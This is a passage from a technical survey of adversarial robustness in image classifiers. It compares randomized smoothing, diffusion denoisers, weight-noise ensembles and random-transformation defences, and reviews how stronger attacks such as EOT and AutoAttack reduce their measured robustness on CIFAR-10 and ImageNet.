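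To test this explanation, Sun and colleagues used plain noise training but dropped the hardest images partway through. At σ = 0.5, this raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0 from 23.7% to 29.0%, about half of SmoothAdv's gain, and clean accuracy barely changed. Part of the apparent benefit of adversarial training may therefore come from concentrating on images that the network can already classify.

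The same experiment includes an adversarial component, which changes the direction of the noise but keeps its length. Alone it reached 34.5% at the same radius, a gain of 10.8 points. Dropping hard images alone gained 5.3 points, and the two together reached 37.0%, a gain of 13.3 points. The two gains overlap a little, but adversarial noise appears to contribute something of its own.

### Limiting the slope of the base classifier

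Another way to change the base classifier is to limit its Lipschitz constant L, the most that a class score can change per unit of ℓ2 change in the input. Smoothing already imposes such a limit. For scores between 0 and 1, averaging over Gaussian noise keeps L below 1/(σ√(2π)), or about 0.4/σ, and Salman and colleagues derived the exact certified radius from a related property. If the base classifier has a smaller constant, its average inherits it, and a lead of g_A − g_B in average score then guarantees a radius of

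$$R=\frac{g_A-g_B}{2L}$$

At σ = 0.5, average scores of 0.8 and 0.2 give a radius of 0.42 under the usual formula. If the scores have a Lipschitz constant of L = 0.4, the radius rises to 0.75. The scores also vary less across noisy copies, so the certificate needs fewer of them. Their variance is at most σ²L², or 0.04 here, compared with 0.16 for a yes-or-no vote that succeeds 80% of the time. Delattre and colleagues combined smoothing with this kind of control in 2024. However, a tight limit on L also pulls the scores closer together, and a small L doesn't help if the network can't separate the classes.

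*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) cites their work on a related point about high noise. When the winning label has less than half of the votes, the simple radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A) certifies nothing, but the version that also counts the runner-up's votes can still give a positive radius. At σ = 1, for example, that radius is 0.29 if the winning label has 40% of the votes and the runner-up has 20%. The difference matters most when noise is strong enough to spread the votes over many labels.

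### Placing a denoiser in front of the classifier

All of these objectives require training a network for smoothing. Denoised smoothing, which Salman proposed in 2020 with a partly different team, leaves the classifier alone and cleans each noisy copy first:

$$f(x+\eta)=f_{\mathrm{clf}}\big(\mathrm{denoise}(x+\eta)\big)$$

The guarantee still holds, but the first denoisers were not good enough to match plain noise training. On ImageNet, the method certified 33% of images at a radius of 0.5, compared with 49% for noise training.

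Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the custom denoiser with a diffusion model. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise in many small steps, and they learn to do so from images with widely varying amounts of noise. A model of this kind expects an input of the form √α·x plus noise of variance 1 − α, where α depends on the step. To use it for smoothing, Carlini and colleagues find the step at which

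$$\sigma^2=\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

They then multiply the noisy image by √α, use the model to estimate the clean image, and pass this estimate to an ordinary classifier.

The diffusion model estimates the clean image in one step instead of the usual chain of steps. The chain produces sharper images, but each step adds fresh noise and the model may fill in details that were never there. Training at many noise levels helps even when the model runs for only one step. On CIFAR-10 images with noise of σ = 0.5, a classifier was 60% accurate after a denoiser trained only at that noise level cleaned the images, and 72% accurate after a standard diffusion model did.

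Without retraining the diffusion model or the classifier, Carlini and colleagues certified 71% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5, which was 14 points above the previous best. Clean accuracy was 83%, compared with 89% for the classifier without smoothing. At a radius of 3, they certified only 13%, while the best specially trained classifier reached 23%. They suggest that under heavy noise the diffusion model tends to produce features of the wrong class. They also used 10,000 noisy copies per image, where earlier work had used 100,000. At σ = 1, certifying a radius of 3 with 10,000 copies allows only about three wrong votes, so the smaller sample may account for some of the shortfall.

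Training data also affects the comparison between denoising and noise training, because the classifiers used with the denoiser had learned from much larger data sets. When Carlini and colleagues used a Wide-ResNet trained only on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was 55.7%, which SmoothAdv had already matched. Continuing to train that network on denoised images raised it to 63.8%. This extra training is another form of noise training, and it added about 8 points even with a strong denoiser in place.

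### Adversarial training with a strong denoiser

Two teams have tested whether an adversarial objective helps further. In *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2024) fine-tune the classifier on denoised images with a two-part loss. The first part is cross-entropy on the denoised copies that the classifier labels correctly, since the others may no longer show the original object. The second is an adversarial loss, which they apply only to images whose copies are all labelled correctly. They compared versions of this loss on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at σ = 1.

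| Loss for continued training | Clean | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on all denoised copies | 54.4% | 39.3% | 28.1% | 17.3% |
| The same, with the adversarial loss | 52.4% | 40.4% | 31.2% | 21.9% |
| Adversarial loss, and cross-entropy on correct copies only | 48.1% | 40.6% | 32.5% | 23.7% |

The first two rows differ only in the adversarial loss, which raises certified accuracy by about 1 point at a radius of 0.5 and 4.6 points at 1.5, but lowers clean accuracy by 2 points. Applying the loss only to selected images was essential. When Jang and colleagues applied it to every image, clean accuracy fell to 11%, about the level of guessing.

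Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, start from the fact that a denoiser never removes the noise exactly. They look for noise that makes the classifier fail after denoising, and train on it:

$$\min_\phi\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\eta}\,-\log f_\phi\big(\mathrm{denoise}(x+\eta)\big)_y\Big]$$

In practice, the adversarial version of the training starts from random noise and usually takes one gradient step. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-110, ordinary training on denoised images gave a certified accuracy of 57.0% at a radius of 0.5 and 42.8% at 1.0, while the adversarial version gave 62.8% and 46.6%. Both gave 69.6% at a radius of 0.25. For the networks used at the smaller radii, clean accuracy was 79.0% with ordinary training and 75.2% with the adversarial version.

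The ImageNet table puts these systems beside the earlier ones. Clean accuracy is for the network used at a radius of 0.5.

| System | Clean | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain noise training | 67% | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% |
| SmoothAdv | 65% | 56% | 45% | 38% | 28% |
| Diffusion denoiser, classifier unchanged (Carlini and colleagues) | 83% | 71% | 54% | 38% | 30% |
| Diffusion denoiser with selective and adversarial losses (Jang and colleagues) | 81% | 72% | 60% | 46% | 39% |
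| Diffusion denoiser, random noise (Hedayatnia and colleagues) | 76% | 68% | 59% | 49% | 39% |
| Diffusion denoiser, adversarial noise (Hedayatnia and colleagues) | 79% | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% |

The last row has the highest certified accuracy at every radius, but Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 100 ImageNet images. Each figure therefore has a standard error of 4 to 5 points, so their lead over Jang and colleagues at a radius of 0.5 or 2.0 is weak evidence of a real difference. The last two rows share a classifier and a denoiser, and the adversarial version is ahead by 1 to 7 points, which agrees with the CIFAR-10 results. The other rows differ in architecture and pre-training data as well as method, and most of the improvement since SmoothAdv probably comes from the architecture, the pre-training data and the denoiser.

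*DiffSmooth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested the same combination by adding a diffusion model to smoothed classifiers that already had robust training. This raised the best certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 1.5 from 36% to 53%. The system also averages the classifier's answers over a small region around each denoised image, so the gain does not come from the diffusion model alone.

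Even with these denoisers, as *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) points out, smoothing can certify only small changes and lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

### Certified gains as evidence of combination

Gradient masking cannot inflate certified accuracy, and a better attack cannot lower it. Salman and colleagues attacked the CIFAR-10 classifiers that Cohen and colleagues had trained with plain noise, and found that their accuracy under attack was lower than SmoothAdv's certified accuracy, an order that no future attack can reverse.

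Most comparisons between two classifiers have only their certified accuracies, which are lower bounds on their true robust accuracies. Suppose one classifier has 40% certified accuracy and 60% true robust accuracy, and another has 50% and 55%. The second has higher certified accuracy but is less robust. A 10-point gain in certified accuracy therefore does not guarantee a 10-point gain in robustness, although it does raise the robust accuracy that a user can rely on.

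These experiments also cannot show whether the gains add up in the sense of the interaction formula, because that would require the certified accuracy of adversarial training without smoothing, and the smoothing theorem gives no certificate for an unsmoothed network. The results establish that an adversarial objective improves a smoothed classifier's certified accuracy, mostly at radii above about half of σ, but not how much smoothing adds to a network that adversarial training has already made robust.

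The certificates are weakest against the ℓ∞ attacks used in most benchmarks. At an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, Salman and colleagues certified 68% of CIFAR-10 images with 86% clean accuracy. Certifying at the usual ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74, and their best classifiers certified 25% of images at 1.75. The leading adversarially trained network correctly classifies 75% of images under AutoAttack at 8/255. The true difference is smaller than 50 points because that network is much larger and its 75% is an upper bound on its robust accuracy, but no known proof closes the gap.

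These experiments test explicit regularisation together with smoothing. They leave out implicit regularisation, since none of the training methods compared adds dropout or weight noise to the network.

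## Benchmark experiments: all three families in one system

Nemcovsky, Zheltonozhskii and colleagues (2019) combined all three families in one system: adversarial training, noise in the weights, and a vote over noisy copies of the input. The first version of their preprint, *Smoothed Inference for Adversarially-Trained Models*, reported 58.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD, and a revision in March 2020 raised this to about 60%. On a small network, the combination gained almost 17 points over adversarial training alone. On a larger one, it beat TRADES alone by 0.3 points, which is less than the sampling error.

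### The system and its voting rules

Nemcovsky and colleagues trained the base classifier with either ordinary adversarial training or TRADES, using PNI or CNI to add learned noise to the weights. At test time, they made M copies of each image, added Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each copy, and ran the network once per copy. The weight noise also changed on every run. They tried every power of two from 1 to 512 for M, and values of σ from 0 to 0.5.

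They compared three ways of combining the M answers:

- Prediction smoothing gives one vote to each copy's top label.
- Soft smoothing averages the class probabilities.
- Weighted smoothing also gives some credit to labels below a copy's first choice.

The rules can give different results. Suppose three of five copies give dog 50%, cat 40% and fox 10%, while the other two give cat 80%, fox 15% and dog 5%. Dog wins the plain vote three to two, but cat has the higher average probability, 56% against 32%. Cat also wins a weighted vote in which a second choice counts as half a vote, 3.5 to 3.

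The choice of smoothing rule made little difference. On one of the ResNet-20 networks, accuracy under PGD was 58.6% with prediction smoothing, 58.5% with weighted smoothing and 58.3% with soft smoothing. Prediction smoothing kept its small lead across networks and attacks. Nemcovsky and colleagues suggest this may be because attackers make better use of the extra information in the other rules than the defender does.

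### What each part adds on ResNet-20

The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-20 under seven-step PGD with a radius of 8/255. Both voting systems use 512 votes.

| System | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 83.8% | 39.1% |
| With PNI | 82.8% | 46.1% |
| With CNI | 78.5% | 48.8% |
| With CNI and voting, no input noise | 84.6% | 52.8% |
| With CNI and voting, input noise of σ = 0.24 | 81.4% | 55.9% |

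CNI accounts for 9.7 points of the gain, voting for 4.0 and input noise for 3.1. These shares depend on the order in which the parts are added. The gain from CNI is the least certain, because CNI's accuracy without voting fell to about 33% when Zheltonozhskii and colleagues used attacks with many more steps.

Voting without input noise seems mainly to correct random errors. With CNI alone, robust accuracy is 62% of clean accuracy. Taking 512 votes raises clean accuracy by six percentage points, and the ratio stays at 62% because robust accuracy rises in proportion. The vote recovers images that the network had misclassified because of the weight noise.

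Input noise, by contrast, lowers clean accuracy by 3.2 points and raises accuracy under PGD by 3.1 points. This could be because the noise smooths the decision boundary or because it interferes with the attack.

The benefit of input noise shrank as the adversarial training became stronger. Nemcovsky and colleagues fine-tuned one CNI network on expectation PGD (EPGD), an attack that averages gradients over several noisy copies, much as EOT does. With voting, this network had 57.3% accuracy without input noise and 58.6% with it. Another network, trained against 56-step PGD, reached 60.1% with almost no input noise (σ = 0.01) and 60.5% at σ = 0.11. One would expect the two defences to overlap in this way if adversarial training makes a network more nearly linear, since smoothing cannot change a linear classifier's answers.

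Voting over the weight noise, by contrast, remained important. Before voting, the network trained on 56-step attacks was much less accurate than the others on both clean and attacked images. After voting, it had the highest robust accuracy, though its clean accuracy was only 78%.

The fine-tuning on EPGD is harder to interpret because the version that scored 58.6% had the worst clean accuracy on validation images. The version with the best clean accuracy scored 55.9%, no better than without the fine-tuning.

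### Training with input noise

Certified smoothing depends heavily on training with noisy inputs, so Nemcovsky and colleagues fine-tuned CNI with noise in the input as well as the weights. Accuracy under PGD was 55.2%, compared with 55.9% for the network trained with weight noise only. The 0.7-point gap is two to three times the standard deviation between runs, so the input noise seems to have slightly reduced accuracy under attack.

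The network did learn to tolerate more noise. Its accuracy under attack peaked at σ = 0.37 instead of 0.24, but the peak was no higher. Nemcovsky and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of noise interfered with each other.

Another experiment suggests a different cause. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing*, applied smoothing to networks trained with ordinary adversarial training and with TRADES. They added the noise only at test time because training on Gaussian noise as well made the results worse. Those networks had no weight noise to interfere with the input noise, so the conflict may be between noise training and adversarial training, perhaps because a small network has trouble fitting both.

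### Wide-ResNet-34

The gain from combining the families almost disappears on a larger network with a better training objective. This table gives CIFAR-10 results for Wide-ResNet-34 under ten-step PGD, again with a radius of 8/255. The smoothed systems use 64 votes.

| System | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 89.7% | 46.6% |
| Adversarial training with PNI | 89.3% | 52.9% |
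| Adversarial training with PNI and smoothing | 89.3% | 54.7% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 56.5% |
| TRADES with PNI and smoothing | 85.7% | 56.8% |
| MART | 83.6% | 57.3% |

Four of these systems show how TRADES combines with the two kinds of randomness, PNI and smoothing. Over the adversarial training baseline, PNI and smoothing together add 8.1 points, and switching to TRADES adds 9.9. Doing both adds 10.2, which is 7.8 points less than the sum of the separate gains, so the defences overlap almost completely. Adding the randomness to TRADES also raises clean accuracy by 0.8 points, but it takes 64 runs of the network per image.

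Nemcovsky and colleagues fairly call this result comparable with the best earlier methods. They also conclude that their work emphasises the importance of using all three families together, but this table supports that conclusion poorly, because MART had the highest robust accuracy and changed only the training objective.

On CIFAR-100, a similar data set with 100 classes, the same architecture's accuracy under PGD was 26.2% with adversarial training, 27.3% with PNI and 29.7% with PNI and smoothing. There is no corresponding result with TRADES.

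*Adversarial robustness via noise injection in smoothed models*, the 2022 journal version, reports 60.3% accuracy for a Wide-ResNet-28-4 under ten-step PGD at 8/255, three points above earlier work, and 13.1% at 35/255, six points above earlier work. The second figure is hard to interpret because a classifier that always gave the same label would score 10%. The attack's step size also matters at this radius, since ten steps of the usual 2/255 would move a pixel by at most 20/255 and leave most of the allowed region unexplored.

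### The missing comparisons

A full test of three families needs eight systems, one for each combination. For ResNet-20, Nemcovsky and colleagues report adversarial training alone, adversarial training with weight noise, and all three families together. The most important omission is adversarial training with smoothing but no weight noise, which is needed to tell whether weight noise contributes anything once smoothing is present. The Wide-ResNet results lack both TRADES with smoothing but no weight noise and TRADES with PNI but no smoothing.

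Addepalli and colleagues come close to testing all three families in one system. They ran adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks on 100 noisy copies of each image, changing every pixel value at random by up to 32/255. They tested the networks against PGD and the four components of AutoAttack. Every system could reject an image instead of classifying it, with a threshold that let it reject at most 10% of the clean test images it would have classified correctly.

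| System | Accepted and correct under all attacks | Accepted and wrong under at least one attack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 44.0% | 30.1% |
| Adversarial training with smoothing | 41.9% | 39.2% |
| TRADES | 44.2% | 26.9% |
| TRADES with smoothing | 42.2% | 40.9% |
| PNI | 25.3% | 47.7% |

Smoothing made both networks worse by both measures. The comparison is imperfect because the unsmoothed networks rejected images for low confidence, while the smoothed ones rejected them for disagreement among votes. PNI's result is lower still, but a random network is at a disadvantage here because a bad draw under any one of the five attacks counts as a failure. Even so, these results are a reason not to assume that smoothing would have helped TRADES without the weight noise.

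### Whether the attacks were strong enough

All of the main results from Nemcovsky and colleagues come from attacks with seven or ten steps. The abstract of *Adversarial robustness via noise injection in smoothed models* likewise claims a significant boost from smoothing only "for a low number of iterations".

In an appendix to the preprint, Nemcovsky and colleagues consider an attacker who knows about the noise but sees only one draw of it. The attacker computes the best change for the noisy image x + η, not for x, so the change includes a random component at right angles to the most damaging direction. This component makes the attack less likely to succeed, and the effect builds up over the steps of PGD. The researchers liken the effect to random gradient obfuscation, a form of gradient masking, which is a reason for concern. They say it is unclear whether an attacker could find a better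 strategy, but EOT is an obvious candidate.

The black-box results also show a warning sign of gradient masking. NAttack left the smoothed CNI network with 51.6% accuracy, below the 55.9% under white-box PGD. That test used eight votes instead of 512, which explains some of the difference. But accuracy rose from 48.8% with one vote to 51.0% with four and 51.6% with eight, so the benefit of extra votes was already shrinking.

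Noise may not have caused this reversal, because NAttack also lowered accuracy more than PGD did on networks without noise. The adversarially trained ResNet-20 scored 33.1% under NAttack and 39.1% under PGD, while MART scored 47.0% and 57.3%. The short PGD attacks therefore seem to have been too weak for the networks without noise as well, which makes the whole comparison less reliable. On Wide-ResNet-34, smoothed PNI kept 55% to 56% accuracy under NAttack, beating MART by at least eight points. However, noise obstructs NAttack, so this lead may not mean the network has fewer adversarial examples.

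Nemcovsky and colleagues give two responses to the suspicion of gradient masking. One is a transferred attack, in which they trained a second CNI network, attacked it and tested the original on the resulting images. With eight votes, the original kept 58.5% accuracy when the attack ignored smoothing and 60.2% when the attack included it. Both figures are above the white-box result, as they should be. But in earlier tests by Zheltonozhskii and colleagues, plain adversarial training kept 58.8% under a transferred attack on the same architecture. If the two tests are comparable, the full system's lead over adversarial training, almost 17 points under PGD, nearly disappears when the attack does not depend on the target's noisy gradients.

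Their other reply is stronger. They attacked the smoothed CNI network with EPGD and with a version of SmoothAdv, averaging the gradients over eight noisy copies at each step. On the unsmoothed network, plain PGD did as much damage as EPGD when given enough computation, while SmoothAdv did less. Smoothing improved accuracy under all three attacks, which suggests that averaging alone does not defeat the system. However, the attacks used at most about 200 gradient computations per image (25 steps with eight copies each), compared with about 4,000 for AutoAttack's version for randomised defences.

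There appears to be no published AutoAttack result for any of these models. Croce and Hein did not include them in their tests, and the journal abstract lists only FGSM, PGD, transferred attacks and NAttack. As a rough guide, AutoAttack reduced the TRADES network's accuracy from 56.4% to 53.1%, so the smoothed version would have to lose less than 3.3 points to gain a clear lead.

The preprint also notes that attacks on smoothed classifiers tend to make an image look like a member of another class, and treats this as indirect evidence of robustness. This evidence is weak, because a later defence had the same property and did well under AutoAttack, but was less robust than it had seemed. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found that gradient masking had inflated that defence's measured robustness.

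### EnResNet

An earlier system gives better evidence that the benefits of internal noise and averaging can add up. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2018) derived it in *ResNets Ensemble via the Feynman-Kac Formalism to Improve Natural and Robust Accuracies* by comparing neural networks to moving particles. Each block of a ResNet adds a correction F(x) to its input x, much as a particle at x moves a short distance with velocity F(x). If the velocities are very irregular, two particles that start close together can end far apart, just as two similar images can receive different labels.

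Adding diffusion, the random jostling of the particles, smooths out these differences. The Feynman–Kac formula then gives the smoothed class probabilities u as an average over random paths:

$$u(\hat x,0)=\mathbb E\big[f(x(1))\,\big|\,x(0)=\hat x\big],\qquad dx=F\,dt+\sigma\,dB_t$$

Here x̂ is the image, f converts the final position into class probabilities, and B is Brownian motion, which adds the random movement. Wang and colleagues approximate the formula by adding Gaussian noise after every block and averaging the outputs of several networks. The theory bounds how much a small change to the image can alter u, but the bound contains a constant that nobody has calculated for a real network, so it does not certify any particular radius.

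The resulting system, EnResNet, combines this noise with ten-step adversarial training and averages up to five jointly trained networks with different weights. Wang and colleagues distinguish it from randomised smoothing because it adds noise to the blocks rather than the input. Because it averages so few networks, it is also closer to an ordinary ensemble than to a vote over hundreds of noisy copies of the input.

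They tested ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 with a 20-step attack at 8/255, averaging gradients over five draws of the noise.

| System, all with adversarial training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 75.1% | 46.0% |
| One network with noise | 77.2% | 49.1% |
| Two networks averaged, no noise | 75.8% | 47.3% |
| Two networks averaged, with noise | 80.3% | 50.1% |
| Five networks averaged, with noise | 82.5% | 51.5% |

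The first four rows include every combination of noise and averaging. Noise alone adds 3.0 points of robust accuracy, averaging two networks adds 1.3, and doing both adds 4.0. The interaction is −0.25 points, well within sampling error, so the gains are roughly additive. With both, clean accuracy improves by more than the sum of the separate gains. Noise makes the networks' errors more random, which may give averaging more to correct.

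The gains are small, though, and a stronger attack reduces them. Croce and Hein measured 45.6% accuracy for the five-network system under AutoAttack, 5.9 points below the original figure. The single plain network would presumably lose accuracy too, and if it lost 3.4 points, as TRADES did, the five-network system's lead would fall from 5.5 points to about 3. Square Attack alone left the system with 78.6% accuracy, close to its 82.4% clean accuracy, which again suggests that noise obstructs black-box attacks much more than white-box ones.

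Larger networks benefited less. For ResNet-110, adding noise and averaging two networks raised robust accuracy from 52.0% to 53.0%. A single Wide-ResNet-34 with noise had the same robust accuracy as TRADES without noise, 56.6%, and its clean accuracy was 1.3 points higher.

### Smoothing in the last layers

Addepalli and colleagues tested their own three-part system, feature-level stochastic smoothing (FLSS), against much stronger attacks. Most of the network is an encoder that turns an image into 512 means and 512 standard deviations. The system draws random features from the distributions these define, passes them to a final layer, and takes a majority vote over 100 draws. Only the final layer runs 100 times, so voting adds about 2% to the computation.

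Training uses adversarial examples and AWP, with several extra terms in the loss. One keeps the random features close to a standard normal distribution, which prevents the network from learning to remove the noise. Another keeps the features of attacked and clean images similar, and two more encourage the network to give the same answer with and without noise. Implicit regularisation therefore needs a good deal of explicit regularisation to work here.

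The table gives accuracy on all CIFAR-10 test images, without rejection, for ResNet-18 networks under six attacks of 100 steps each.

| System | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 83.8% | 49.1% |
| TRADES | 81.8% | 49.4% |
| AWP | 80.6% | 49.8% |
| FLSS, noise off at test time | 80.5% | 50.6% |
| FLSS, vote over 100 draws | 77.7% | 51.0% |

The full system beats AWP by 1.2 points of robust accuracy, and two thirds of that gain remains when the noise is turned off. Voting adds only 0.4 points of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by 2.8 points. On CIFAR-100, voting adds nothing to robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by 4.4 points.

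Smoothing by voting could also conflict with the rest of the system and lower robust accuracy. When Addepalli and colleagues removed the term that keeps the features close to a standard normal distribution, robust accuracy was 53.5% with the noise off and 49.2% with voting. Without the term that makes answers on attacked images consistent, the figures were 53.4% and 48.9%. Without the separate training step on clean images, they were 53.2% and 48.1%.

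Averaging gradients over 10, 50 or 100 draws did not make PGD stronger against FLSS, so FLSS's small gain probably does not come from noisy gradients. When the system could reject images, the results still depended on the choice of attacks. Under PGD and the four components of AutoAttack, FLSS accepted and correctly classified 51.1% of images, compared with 44.1% for AWP. The six stronger attacks reduced FLSS to 43.2% and left AWP at 44.1%. FLSS still accepted fewer misclassified images than AWP (33.7% against 39.1%), so its remaining advantage was in rejecting errors.

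## Attack studies: what remains when the attacker allows for randomness

The developers of a randomised defence usually run the first attacks on it, and outside researchers have often found those attacks too weak. In 2018 Athalye and colleagues used EOT to break several defences that altered the image or the network at random. In 2020 Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues showed in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that several newer random defences were ineffective too. Many researchers concluded that an attack on a random defence has to average gradients over several draws. Gao and colleagues, whose theorem on invariance came up earlier, tested this conclusion.

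### Attacks without averaging

They first tested a defence that rotates each image by a random angle of up to 90 degrees either way. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs at 8/255, an attack of ten steps with five draws per step always succeeded. So did an attack of fifty steps with one draw per step, which takes the same amount of computation.

Gao and colleagues then returned to five defences that EOT had already broken. One, from Guo and colleagues, changed the image at random, and another, from Xie and colleagues, randomly resized and padded it. The third was stochastic activation pruning, and the other two came from Xiao and colleagues and from Roth and colleagues. Gao's team kept the original attack code, except that they turned off EOT's averaging and changed the number and size of the steps.

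| Defence | Gradients per image, with averaging | Success | Gradients per image, without averaging | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random image transformations | 30,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 30,000 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | 5,000 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 100,000 | 100% | 40,000 | 98.4% |
| Roth and colleagues | 4,000 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% |

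These defences were not random enough to stop even an attack designed for fixed networks. Their developers could have found this out by running standard PGD for longer with smaller steps.

Small steps work because they are a kind of averaging. Each wrong step moves the pixel only slightly, so the more frequent right steps outweigh the wrong ones over time. In the earlier invented example, where a single draw gave the right direction 60% of the time, steps of 2/255 left the pixel at about 55% of its maximum useful change. Steps of 0.5/255 would eventually bring it to about 87%, and steps of 0.1/255 to about 97%. A researcher who lengthens an attack should therefore also try shrinking its steps.

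### Smoothing at higher noise levels

Averaging does help the attacker once a defence is random enough. Gao and colleagues attacked the smoothed ImageNet classifiers of Cohen and colleagues, this time aiming for a particular wrong label. At σ = 0.25, plain PGD did well if it ran for enough steps. At σ = 0.5, with 1,000 gradient computations in each case, the attack succeeded on 40.3% of images using 100 steps with ten draws each, and on 34.8% using 1,000 steps with one draw each. Attacking Adv-BNN also required EOT. In Zimmermann's test on STL-10, averaging erased the Bayesian network's advantage over plain adversarial training.

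The smoothing result is consistent with the certificates. An ℓ∞ change of 8/255 to an ImageNet photograph can have an ℓ2 length of 12.2, while the largest radius that 100,000 noisy copies can certify at σ = 0.5 is about 1.9. The 40.3% success rate is for causing a chosen error. Causing any error is easier, so the classifier would not necessarily resist the other 59.7% of attacks if any error counted as success.

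Gao and colleagues also measured the effect of training a network to tolerate its own defence. They used Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and took a majority vote over 500 runs. One defence was a reduced version of BaRT ("barrage of random transforms"), which applies a random series of operations such as blurs and colour changes. After fine-tuning on transformed images, clean accuracy rose above 90% and attacks succeeded almost every time. With the other defence, smoothing, targeted attacks almost never worked at σ of 0.3 or more before fine-tuning, but worked much more often afterwards.

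These success rates exclude some images, so a higher rate need not mean lower robust accuracy over all images. BaRT still has almost no robust accuracy over all images, because the attack on it nearly always succeeds. For smoothing, it is still unclear whether fine-tuning made the system less robust overall or only restored correct answers that the attacker could then make wrong.

### Random transformations with adversarial training

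The full BaRT had a strong reputation. Its developers, Raff and colleagues, reported in 2019 that it raised robust accuracy 24-fold over earlier defences. No one showed otherwise for three years, partly because some of its operations, such as JPEG compression, have no useful gradient. Raff and colleagues had dealt with this by training a small network to imitate each operation and using that network's gradient.

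Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, found that the imitations weakened the attack. They rebuilt BaRT because its developers could not release the code or weights. Their copy had 88.1% clean accuracy on Imagenette. At a radius of 16/255, an attack using the imitations' gradients reduced this to 52.3%, while using the true gradient wherever one existed reduced it to 25.2%. Treating every operation as if it did nothing also worked better than the imitations, reducing accuracy to 36.5%. One likely reason is that each output pixel of an imitation network depended only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away, and cropping a 224 by 224 image moves pixels much further.

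A defence may fail only because it was badly tuned, so Sitawarin and colleagues next tried to build the best one they could. They used only differentiable image operations, searched automatically for the best settings, and averaged the class probabilities over many transformed copies of each image. The resulting defence is similar to randomised smoothing, but uses various image operations instead of Gaussian noise.

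They also built a stronger attack. Ordinary EOT averages the loss over random draws, and they found that its gradient estimates varied greatly between sets of draws. Their attack computes the loss from averaged scores, as SmoothAdv does from averaged probabilities, and takes further steps to reduce this variation.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy, 8/255 | Imagenette accuracy, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1% | 89.0% |
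| Standard AutoAttack with ten draws per gradient | 61.1% | 85.5% |
| PGD with EOT | 33.8% | 70.8% |
| Sitawarin and colleagues' attack | 29.9% | 6.3% |

On Imagenette, a researcher who stopped at PGD with EOT would have overestimated robust accuracy by at least 64 percentage points. AutoAttack's version for randomised defences did even worse, leaving accuracy at 88.6%, almost the same as with no attack. Sitawarin and colleagues explain that AutoAttack saves time by no longer attacking an image once the network misclassifies it. Against a random network, that first error may be luck, and the network often labels the image correctly on the next run. Buntender objected to this weakness.

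Finally, Sitawarin and colleagues combined the transformations with adversarial training in a system called AdvRT. During training, they attacked the transformed network with 50 steps of their new attack. Their results together cover systems with neither defence, each defence alone, and both.

| System | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | Imagenette, clean | Imagenette, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
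| Ordinary training | 95.1% | 0% | 95.4% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 81.9% | 45.3% | 78.3% | 37.1% |
| TRADES | 81.3% | 46.9% | 87.4% | 33.2% |
| Random transformations | 81.1% | 29.9% | 89.0% | 6.3% |
| AdvRT | 80.7% | 41.3% | 88.8% | 8.7% |

Adding adversarial training to the transformations (AdvRT) improves robustness by 11.4 points on CIFAR-10 but only 2.3 on Imagenette, so the large gain claimed in the paper's abstract holds only on CIFAR-10. The two defences conflict, because AdvRT is less robust than adversarial training alone on both data sets, by 4.0 points on CIFAR-10 and 28.4 on Imagenette.

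Sitawarin and colleagues blame the attack used in training. Even their best attack needed more than a thousand steps against the transformed network before accuracy levelled off, so the 50 steps used in training produced weak adversarial examples, and the network learned to resist only those. Athalye and colleagues gave the same explanation for the conflict between thermometer encoding and adversarial training. Training with a thousand-step attack would test this explanation directly, but it required too much computation to try.

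The difference between the data sets fits this explanation. On CIFAR-10, weak and strong attacks gave similar results (33.8% and 29.9%), so weak training examples should have done little harm. On Imagenette the results were far apart, and AdvRT fell furthest behind there. If this explanation is right, randomness harms adversarial training by weakening the developer's own attack, and better attacks would reduce the conflict, though nobody has shown that randomness would then help.

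### Diffusion purification and trained filters

Diffusion purification has been harder to test. DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022, adds noise to the image, runs a diffusion model through many denoising steps, and gives the result to an ordinary classifier. It offers no certificate, unlike the one-step denoising of Carlini and colleagues.

Guesmi and Shafique (2025), in *DRIFT*, tested it on ImageNet at 4/255 as a rival to their own defence. The first column of robust accuracies is for an attacker who does not know about the purification, and the second is for one who uses EOT.

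| Classifier behind DiffPure | Attack | Attacker unaware | Attacker using EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-v2 | PGD | 65.4% | 36.4% |
| ResNet-v2 | AutoAttack | 67.0% | 40.9% |
| DeiT-S | PGD | 61.6% | 37.6% |
| DeiT-S | AutoAttack | 63.2% | 43.2% |

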